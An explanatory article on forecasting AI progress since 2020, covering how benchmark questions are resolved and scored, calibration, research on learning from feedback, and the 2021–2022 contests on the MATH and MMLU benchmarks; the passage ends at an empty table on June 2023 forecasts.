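# Rapid AI progress since 2020 as feedback for people who forecast AI

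## How forecasts of AI progress are made, scored and checked

AI forecasting means assigning dates and probabilities to future AI capabilities and their consequences. People have made such predictions since the field began in the 1950s, but for most of that time nobody could check them because they were vague or their dates were far off. This changed from about 2020, as companies released new AI models every few months and published their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to measure progress numerically. Forecasters began to write questions about those scores with deadlines a few months or a year away, and they have since been able to measure their errors repeatedly.

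### A forecasting question written out

A forecasting question specifies in advance the quantity to predict, the deadline, and the source that will settle the answer. A typical one is *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) on Metaculus, a public website that collects and combines its users' forecasts. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days each. Forecasters predicted the highest percentage of those problems that any AI system would have solved by the deadline. The question opened on 4 December 2024 as part of a survey for 2025 run by AI Digest, a website about AI developments. Manifold, where people bet play money, had a market of the same name. That market was resolved using the number AI Digest reported, and a score exactly on the boundary between two brackets counted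 toward the higher one.

A forecaster submits a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely they think each possible score is. In early 2025 the combined curve of fifteen Metaculus users had quartiles at about 52%, 66% and 78%, meaning the group saw a one in four chance that the best score would fall below 52%, and the same chance for 52% to 66%, 66% to 78%, and above 78%. The result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, so the group had expected too much. In a later snapshot of the same question, the Metaculus estimate was 42.4%. That was much closer, but the later forecasters had less of the year left to predict. A fair comparison has to account for this lead time, the time between a forecast and its resolution.

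Questions are resolved by checking them against what happened, and the result often depends on details in the rules. SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark in the 2025 survey, consists of 500 real software problems. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that a model called o3 had scored 71.7% on it. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) did not count that score, because o3 had had five attempts at each problem and the rules allowed one. Sometimes a question lapses because its source disappears, as happened to one in the survey that depended on OpenAI's own rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI dropped the category. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September*, a 2026 question in four parts, three parts resolved to a number and the site annulled the fourth, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Question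 writers try to plan for such problems. Under the rules of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, a revised version of the benchmark counts if it is about as difficult as the old one.

Reading a question's resolution rules closely can help a forecaster more than knowing about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland forecasts whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid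 flow. The institute called the problem "apparently" settled but awarded no prize and still lists it as active, according to MathWorld. The waiting period alone should make the 2027 question resolve No. If so, Mayland's 2% will score almost perfectly, even though AI produced the mathematics more than a year before the deadline.

### Brier scores and log scores

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who knows nothing can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. According to staff at Metaculus, one who instead picks probabilities at random will average 0.33.

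In March 2025, fourteen people answering Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025) together gave an 18% chance that this would happen by the middle of May. It did not, so their Brier score was 0.18², or about 0.03. If it had, their score would have been 0.82², or about 0.67.

The log score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. One takes the logarithm of that probability and, to make lower better, drops the minus sign. The two rules agree about most forecasts and part company over confident mistakes:

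| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 6.91 |

A Brier score can never be worse than 1, so a forecaster who gave 0.1% to something that then happened scores only slightly worse than one who gave 5%. Under the log score, the penalty for the 0.1% forecast is more than double the penalty for the 5% forecast, and a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty. The log score therefore penalizes false certainty more heavily, but it also lets one bad question outweigh a long record.

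Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24 if they report 60%, and a worse one of 0.33 if they report 90%. Prizes can weaken this incentive to be honest. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) run a monthly survey with rewards for accuracy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, they warn that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. When only first place counts, a long shot is a sensible bet even though it usually loses.

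A Brier score depends on how predictable the questions are as well as on the forecaster's skill. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will average 0.25 on questions where the chance is 50% and 0.09 on questions where it is 90%. If the average score falls from one year to the next, forecasters may have improved, or the questions may have become easier. Distinguishing the two requires a baseline forecast on the same questions, such as a trend extrapolation that mechanically continues the recent rate of change.

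Forecasts that give a distribution over numbers need a slightly different scoring rule. Metaculus has used one that amounts to averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold (will the result be below 10%, below 11%, and so on). Murphy and colleagues instead ask for three percentiles of the distribution. Because a 25th percentile is supposed to be low, they penalize setting it too high three times as heavily as setting it too low by the same amount. On the FrontierMath question, the Metaculus group's 25th percentile was about 11 points above the result, the kind of miss this rule penalizes more.

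### Percentiles, calibration and bias

Forecasters who grade themselves often write that "the outcome fell at my 66th percentile". This means they had put 66% of their probability on lower values and 34% on higher ones, so the outcome was somewhat above their middle guess and well within what they thought likely. A high percentile means progress was faster than expected if the quantity is a benchmark score, but slower than expected if it is a date, because the event came later than the middle guess.

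The percentile at which a single outcome falls in a forecast is almost no evidence of the forecaster's skill. Over many questions, though, outcomes should fall evenly across the percentiles of a good forecaster's predictions, with about half between the 25th and the 75th. This match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. For example, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.

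Two forecasters can be poorly calibrated in different ways that a count of misses doesn't distinguish. For example, two people might each forecast ten benchmark scores, giving ranges that they think have a 50% chance of containing the result. Each should catch about five results, but each catches only two. The first person's eight misses all lie above the range. This is bias, meaning error that leans one way, here toward too little progress, and shifting every forecast upward would correct it. The second person misses four times above and four times below, so shifting the ranges wouldn't help. They are too narrow and need to be widened.

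Ten questions also provide fewer than ten independent tests of a forecaster. Epoch AI notes that performance on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey tends to rise and fall together, perhaps because the benchmarks all reflect one underlying level of ability. One strong model can push all ten results above the forecasts in the same month, which is closer to one surprise than to ten.

### Why questions about AI resolve quickly

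AI since 2020 has given forecasters more chances to be wrong than most long-range subjects do, because new models kept coming, developers published scores with each release, and the target was usually a number that left little room for dispute. The first big surprise, on a set of competition problems called MATH, came within a year of the forecasts, and later ones came faster. When the AI Digest survey opened on 30 November 2024, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%, and early respondents forecast what it would be at the end of 2025. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI reported about 24% for o3. Binksmith and colleagues point out that this already exceeded the median of the earlier forecasts, a year before the deadline.

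Another source of results is METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its main measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the task time horizon: the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent completes with 50% success. METR pays skilled professionals to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Using 80% instead gives a stricter measure and a shorter time horizon. The paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters could then predict whether that trend would continue.

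A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long an agent works alone, and the agent usually finishes much faster. The agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so a forecast that was off by a factor of two might have been off by less than the measurement error. Since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and most benchmarks similarly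 become less informative as models improve.

METR added new models to its list on fifteen dates between March 2025 and May 2026. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May. On 8 May, before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, an increase that covered most of the predicted rise.

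Questions about when human-level AI will arrive had gone decades without resolving, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In the same spring survey, the median expert expected such a system in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, so many of the panelists will wait decades to have their forecasts scored.

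### Who forecasts

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. Most earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency; others qualified later through a similar open competition. The questions were mostly geopolitical, so the case for consulting superforecasters on AI rests on their habits of reasoning, such as Mayland's attention to rules and base rates, and on the hope that these habits work in a new field.

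Domain experts know the subject but, unlike superforecasters, were not selected for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey and the experts 44, so a gap in accuracy between the two groups could reflect effort as well as talent.

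Anyone can forecast on crowd platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold. Their strength is that forecasts can change daily as news arrives, but a given forecast may come from only a few people, as with the fifteen who forecast FrontierMath. Large surveys of AI researchers reach thousands of people, who mostly answer once and seldom see a score. The AI Digest survey falls between the two. Its 421 respondents came largely through social media and a newsletter, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so the results represent one school of thought better than the whole field. A few individuals also publish forecasts under their own names and grade them afterwards.

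These forecasters have all had more feedback than earlier generations of AI forecasters, so we can ask whether they have improved. We can test this by comparing one round, a dated collection of forecasts that someone later scores, with the next, allowing for differences in difficulty and lead time. It is harder to tell whether any improvement extends to other kinds of question. Capability questions, about what AI systems will be able to do or score by a given date, now resolve within months, but nobody has received a score to learn from on catastrophe questions, about whether AI will cause mass death, extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Anyone deciding whom to believe about catastrophe therefore has to rely on transfer, the carrying over of skill or credibility from one kind of question to another. It is not obvious that practice at forecasting benchmark scores makes people better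 at forecasting anything else.

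## What forecasters can learn from feedback: theory and training experiments

Frequent feedback does not always improve judgment. Psychologists studied when feedback helps long before anyone scored forecasts of AI benchmarks, and their experiments give some idea of what to expect. People who see how they did often become less biased and less overconfident, sometimes after a single round. They improve much less at telling which events will happen, unless they also learn more about the subject.

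### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if experience there gives people an accurate picture of the cases they will later judge, and "wicked" if the picture is misleading. His standard example is an early 20th-century New York doctor who was famous for spotting typhoid early. The doctor felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. He got quick, clear feedback, but he wrongly concluded from it that he was good at diagnosing typhoid.

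Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the setting where people learn with the setting where they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. Their example is a personnel manager who selects staff with a test. The manager's experience carries over if new applicants resemble past ones. In a wicked environment, the manager may never see how low scorers would have worked out, because nobody hired them, or may not notice that the applicant pool has changed. A larger sample collected the same way might not help.

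By this standard, benchmark questions are kinder than most long-range forecasting. Forecasts hardly affect the scores, and next year's questions look much like last year's. Developers do some filtering by choosing which scores to publish, but the main weakness is that the pace of progress can change between the period people learn from and the period they forecast. Hogarth and colleagues allow that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. A steady trend, such as the one METR found in task time horizons, would meet that condition unless its pace suddenly changed. Questions about new capabilities often require predictions beyond the range of past data, which also count as wicked.

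### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied the skill of fire commanders and nurses. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly did not. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment contains regularities and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Fire commanders can sense that a building is about to collapse because collapses have early signs and the commanders have been to many fires. Any public sign that a share is underpriced would already have moved its price, so traders cannot sense underpricing in the same way.

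Kahneman and Klein group long-term political forecasts with forecasts of share prices. They cite Philip Tetlock's research, in which experts forecasting political events years ahead did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. People can still improve at judgments that involve a lot of uncertainty. Poker players do, because good bets win more often over many hands.

Benchmark questions meet the first condition fairly well over a year or so, since scores mostly rise and newer models mostly beat older ones. The feedback is also fast and usually unambiguous. But practice is harder to get. A poker player can play hundreds of hands in a week, while someone who answers a dozen benchmark questions a year will have answered only sixty after five years.

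Forecasters can also calculate instead of relying on intuition, and simple formulas often do as well as experts or better. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgments with those made by formula. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency, because people give different answers to the same case on different days. These results are a good reason to compare AI forecasters with a trend extrapolation.

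Even real experts tend to be better at some tasks in their field than at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated" expertise. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Financial analysts get ample feedback on short-term judgments but slow, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones, and the confidence they earn in their short-term judgments can carry over to their long-term ones. A forecaster with a good record on this year's AI benchmark scores faces much the same risk when forecasting AI in 2040.

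### Knowing the outcome and knowing what went wrong

Researchers distinguish several kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback is information about what happened. Performance feedback describes the forecaster's record, for example that only 60% of the events they called 80% likely took place. Environmental feedback is information about the subject being forecast.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared several kinds of feedback. Participants made 55 forecasts of American college football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Outcome feedback, which gave only the results of the games, had very little effect. Feedback about calibration helped, but all the improvement came between the second and third sessions. Feedback about how well their probabilities separated winners from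 losers helped little more than outcome feedback. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it cannot show how much people would have changed through experience alone.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, included such a group. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, some students saw a graph of their own calibration and got a few minutes of advice, others heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest did an unrelated task. All then judged 100 new slides. Overconfidence here is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

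| Training | Correct, hard slides | Overconfidence, hard slides | Correct, easy slides | Overconfidence, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own calibration | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 points | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 points |
| Art history | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 points | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 points |
| None | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 points | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 points |

Students who studied their own record became less confident but hardly more knowledgeable. The lecture taught other students to recognize the periods, but on the easy slides their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. People who follow AI closely may be more like the students who had the lecture. They learn a lot about the subject from each new model, but unless they also keep a record of how their own forecasts turn out, they could become more overconfident as they become better informed.

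Outcome feedback can reduce a bias without making forecasts more accurate. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, gave people ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries and asked them to forecast the next year's figure. Half of them saw the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts. People who saw no outcomes guessed too high by an average of 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for those who did, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. But the average size of the error was 0.88 points in both groups, because the forecasts of people who saw outcomes were more widely scattered. Niu and Harvey suspect that the outcomes made inflation look more volatile and that people reproduced this volatility in their forecasts. In a second experiment, more feedback worked no better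 than less. An AI forecaster who has been too cautious could similarly learn to predict faster progress but lose the benefit by overreacting to each new surprise.

The form of the feedback may matter too. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) asked people to forecast share prices. Simple outcome feedback improved the forecasters' calibration but not their skill. Their skill improved when they saw the outcomes in the same format as their forecasts, or when they received a score with details of their calibration.

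Forecasters learn so little from outcomes partly because outcomes don't show them what to change. For instance, the Metaculus group that forecast the 2025 FrontierMath score could see afterwards that it had expected too high a score, but not why. Its forecasters may have extrapolated from the sudden jump in the best score in December 2024, or underestimated how hard the remaining problems were. Correcting the first mistake would mean being more cautious after any sudden jump, while correcting the second would mean looking more closely at the benchmark. Forecasters can tell which mistake they made only if they wrote down their reasons at the time and check those as well as the number.

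### Training and practice in forecasting tournaments

The best evidence on real forecasting comes from the geopolitical tournaments that produced the first superforecasters. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analyzed four yearly rounds between 2011 and 2015, each with 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The organizers randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module of less than an hour on base rates, averaging different estimates, and common biases. The trained group's Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's, roughly the difference between 0.20 and 0.18. Forecasters in both groups could see their scores and rankings, so the training improved accuracy beyond what feedback alone had achieved.

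Experience alone had no clear effect. Forecasters who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers with the same training. The comparison is imperfect because the keenest people were more likely to return, while the project moved its best forecasters into separate teams. People who made more forecasts on each question did tend to be more accurate. Chang and colleagues attribute this to focused practice, but people who update often also have fresher information, which would improve their scores even if they had learned nothing.

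In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which lessons they had used for each forecast. The lesson associated with the most accurate forecasts was to look for a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. For a benchmark question, this might be how far the top scores on other difficult benchmarks rose in their first year. Mellers and colleagues found in the same project that working in teams and grouping top performers together also improved accuracy. Waiting for questions to resolve was therefore not the most effective way for forecasters to improve.

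### The effective number of independent lessons

A forecaster with twenty resolved benchmark questions has learned less than the number suggests, because the errors tend to be related. Suppose that every error has the same variance *v* and that each pair of errors has correlation *r*. If the errors were independent, the average of *n* of them would have variance *v*/*n*. With correlation, the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The number of independent questions that would pin down the forecaster's average error equally well is therefore

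*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 20 questions with *r* = 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more questions barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Average correlation | 10 questions | 20 questions | 100 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.73 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

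The last row uses a figure from Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study, which *One Capability or Many?* (2026) summarizes. Across 591 language models and twelve tests, the average correlation between two tests was 0.73. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also cites a study that found a lower average of 0.56. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

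Benchmark scores move together partly because bigger models and better training raise many skills at once, and partly because developers report a new model's results on many benchmarks on the same day. Scores are less closely correlated in some areas. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found that the main factor explained 55% of the variation in scores on twelve benchmarks of understanding the physical world. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one capability number per model predicts scores well, but it also describes a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models, which are strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics.

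The 0.73 is only a rough guide, because these studies measure whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another, while the formula requires the correlation between forecasting errors. That correlation could be lower, because each benchmark has its own ceiling and rules, or higher, because someone who misjudges the overall pace of AI will misjudge it on every question.

Forecasters learn more from new rounds than from extra questions in the same round. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a round and zero between rounds, ten rounds of two questions are worth about 13 independent questions, while a single round of twenty is worth about 1.9. This calculation applies only to a forecaster's average error. Twenty questions from one round can still show that someone underrates progress in coding compared with mathematics, because a surprise common to both cancels out.

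### When a change of mind reveals an error

Forecasters can also learn from their own revisions, before any question resolves. A coherent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether any model will pass 50% on some benchmark this year, and a new model is due in June. They think there is a one in four chance that the new model will be impressive. If it is, they would raise their forecast to 70%, and if not, they would put it at 30%. Today's forecast should be ¼ × 70% + ¾ × 30% = 40%. A forecaster who says 30% now is ignoring the chance they already give to an impressive model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has applied this reasoning to how worried people are about AI risk.

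It follows that nobody should be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, on average. If a forecaster's upward revisions are usually followed by more upward revisions, they are probably under-reacting and should have revised by more the first time.

A single run of revisions cannot prove this. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in each quarter of the year, so its total chance is 20%. If nothing happens, a rational forecaster goes from 20% to 16%, 11%, 6% and then 0%. This run of downward revisions will happen four times out of five. Large rises are rarer but possible. A coherent forecaster who starts at 10% will reach 90% at most one time in nine, because nine in ten of the events that reach 90% must happen, and only one in ten happens overall. Several forecasts that rise together are not much stronger evidence if they all rose on news of the same model.

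*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turned the coherence condition into a test. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from ¼ × ¾ to zero.

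Over many questions, too much movement suggests over-reaction and too little suggests under-reaction. One sequence of forecasts can be enough to reveal excessive movement. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, which takes about eleven swings between 25% and 75%. There is no similar lower limit, since a rational forecaster might have been waiting for big news that never came. The test can also miss a steady drift. Someone who climbs from 10% to 100% in nine equal steps has a total movement of 0.09, exactly the initial uncertainty, even if they make the same climb every time.

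Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters in the geopolitical tournaments and found that their forecasts moved 20% too much on average. One might suspect that AI forecasters who keep raising their estimates are instead under-reacting, but both could be true. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters might likewise adjust their forecasts too much after a minor benchmark result and too little when a new model doubles the best score.

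The coherence condition applies to probabilities but not to median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a capability will arrive in 2028 and a 60% chance that it will arrive in 2040, so their median is 2040. They expect a result next year that has a 60% chance of raising the probability of 2028 to 60% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 10%. The average is still 40%, as the condition requires. But the median has a 60% chance of moving to 2028 and will otherwise stay at 2040, so the forecaster can rationally expect it to get earlier. Surveys of AI researchers often report median dates, so a series of ever earlier medians does not by itself show that the researchers were under-reacting. The probability they give for arrival by a fixed year is a better test.

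## The tournaments of 2021 and 2022 on benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest in which people forecast AI scores on four benchmarks up to four years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about two of the same benchmarks in a larger tournament in 2022. Forecasters in the first contest badly underestimated the first year's progress on both. Forecasters in the second could have learned from that mistake, and some did, but most still expected too little progress.

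### What MATH and MMLU test

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose if he has a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. He can choose two yellow marbles or any of six pairs of different colors, so the answer is 7. A program checks the model's final answer, and the problems aren't multiple choice, so guessing hardly helps. Six university students each tried 20 problems by hand in an hour. One who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and one who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for high-school students, solved 90%.

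The best model solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that large gains would probably require new algorithms. They calculated that, if this trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach 40%. GPT-3, one of the largest models of the time, had 175 billion, or about 10¹¹.

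*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a knowledge test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. An easy question asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). A harder one describes a patient with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged blood vessel explains it. Random guessing scores 25%. People without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts answering in their own fields would score about 89.8%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the best model they tested scored 48.9%.

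Steinhardt helped create both benchmarks, so he was asking forecasters about tests he knew well.

### The Hypermind contest

The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Steinhardt's group offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark, spread over forecasts for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Anyone could sign up, though later accounts often call the participants superforecasters. Besides MATH and MMLU, participants forecast how well AI systems would recognize actions in video clips and label images altered slightly to fool them, a test of "adversarial robustness".

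| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Video recognition improved slightly faster than the group expected, and robustness improved more slowly. The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the group's 90% ranges. Both misses came from advances in language models, so they aren't independent, and their size is better evidence than their number. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, the forecasters had considered it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH by June 2022.

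The MMLU forecast soon proved too low. In December 2021, four months into the contest, a DeepMind model called Gopher reached 60.0%, above the group's median for the following June. Another DeepMind model, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% in March 2022, the highest score by the end of the contest. On MATH, forecasters saw no sign that their forecast was wrong until the last day.

### How MATH scores went from 7% to 50%

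The record on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues describe it in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). They started with PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, which scored 8.8%. They then trained it further on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics, keeping the formulas that ordinary data cleaning often removes. This raised the score to 33.6%. Finally, they had the model solve each problem 64 times and took its most common answer. The score rose to 50.3%, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones agree.

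Hendrycks and colleagues had been partly right about MATH, since size alone was not enough. PaLM was three times the size of GPT-3 and still did poorly. But within sixteen months, Minerva passed 40% by training on more mathematical text and taking a majority vote among its sampled answers. It had less than a billionth of a billionth of the parameters they had projected. They had also found that models were less accurate when they wrote out the steps before answering, but Minerva wrote out its steps on every problem.

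Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. The best published score before that day was 6.9%, so if the paper had come out a day later, the question would have resolved near 7% and the group's forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The group's underestimate of progress would then have shown up a year later, since it had forecast only 21% for June 2023. When progress comes in jumps, the score on a single date depends heavily on whether a jump comes just before or just after it, so it is safer to judge the MATH forecasts on the whole series. The group's 2021 median for June 2025 was 52%, and by January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to the resolution of Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

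### Whether the forecasters had simply done a poor job

Steinhardt considered several excuses for the forecasters, and he later gave a talk on the subject, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). The prizes were small, averaging about $80 per participant for each benchmark, or $20 per date, which is too little to pay for much research. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be on some questions, so forecasters could not always allow for a large surprise. And the participants may have lacked the right skills, since most professional forecasting is about geopolitics.

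Eli Lifland, a participant, later estimated how much the limit on width had affected his forecasts. On MATH he had not reached the limit, though he would have liked a curve with a longer upper tail. He was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have drawn any curve he wanted. On MMLU he thought there was a 40% chance that a wider curve would have put the result in his 90% range. So the software may explain part of the miss on MMLU, but not the one on MATH.

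Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI. They used different software that did not limit the width of their forecasts, and he paid them a high hourly rate, so none of the three excuses applies. They gave about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50.3% by 2026, and models reached that level four years early. This is the best evidence that the result would have surprised careful forecasters too, although it is only one forecast by one group.

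A better comparison class might have helped the forecasters. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed to LAMBADA, an older test of language models on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Only a few models had attempted MATH when the contest began, so nobody had yet tried the obvious improvements. The reader chose LAMBADA after seeing the result, but when Steinhardt's research group examined the history of many benchmarks in July 2022, they often found very large early gains followed by slower ones.

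Steinhardt believed that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind group, but his evidence was thin. He had found the forecast of 52% by 2025 surprisingly high, and he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had also told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. None of these people had published a forecast that anyone could score, so he urged researchers to write some down.

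### The forecasts for June 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt followed his own advice and published forecasts, with his reasons, of the best scores on MATH and MMLU a year later in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). He and his research group spent an hour on the forecasts and used several methods for each benchmark.

For MATH, they first extrapolated the trend. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark came out, which would take it to 85% by June 2023. Gains usually slow after an early jump, so they assumed 60% of the previous pace, which gave 71%. They then listed ways to improve on Minerva and guessed how many points each would add. If a large company tried, they expected a gain of about 21 points, which also gave 71%. They used a count of how often companies published major language models to put the chance of no real progress at 12%. Steinhardt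 then raised the forecast slightly, to a final median of 73%, partly because he had underestimated progress before and partly because the median on Metaculus was 74%.

For MMLU, he noticed that Chinchilla had the best overall score, 67.5%, but Minerva beat it by about 20 points on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. A model that combined the strengths of these two existing models would therefore score about 67.5 + 20/3, or roughly 74%, without any new idea. Allowing for further progress, he chose a median of 82%. The Hypermind median at the time was 72.5%, below that combined score, and he wrote that this seemed too low.

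| June 2023 | Hypermind median, July 2022 | Steinhardt's median | Result | Percentile of the result in Steinhardt's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
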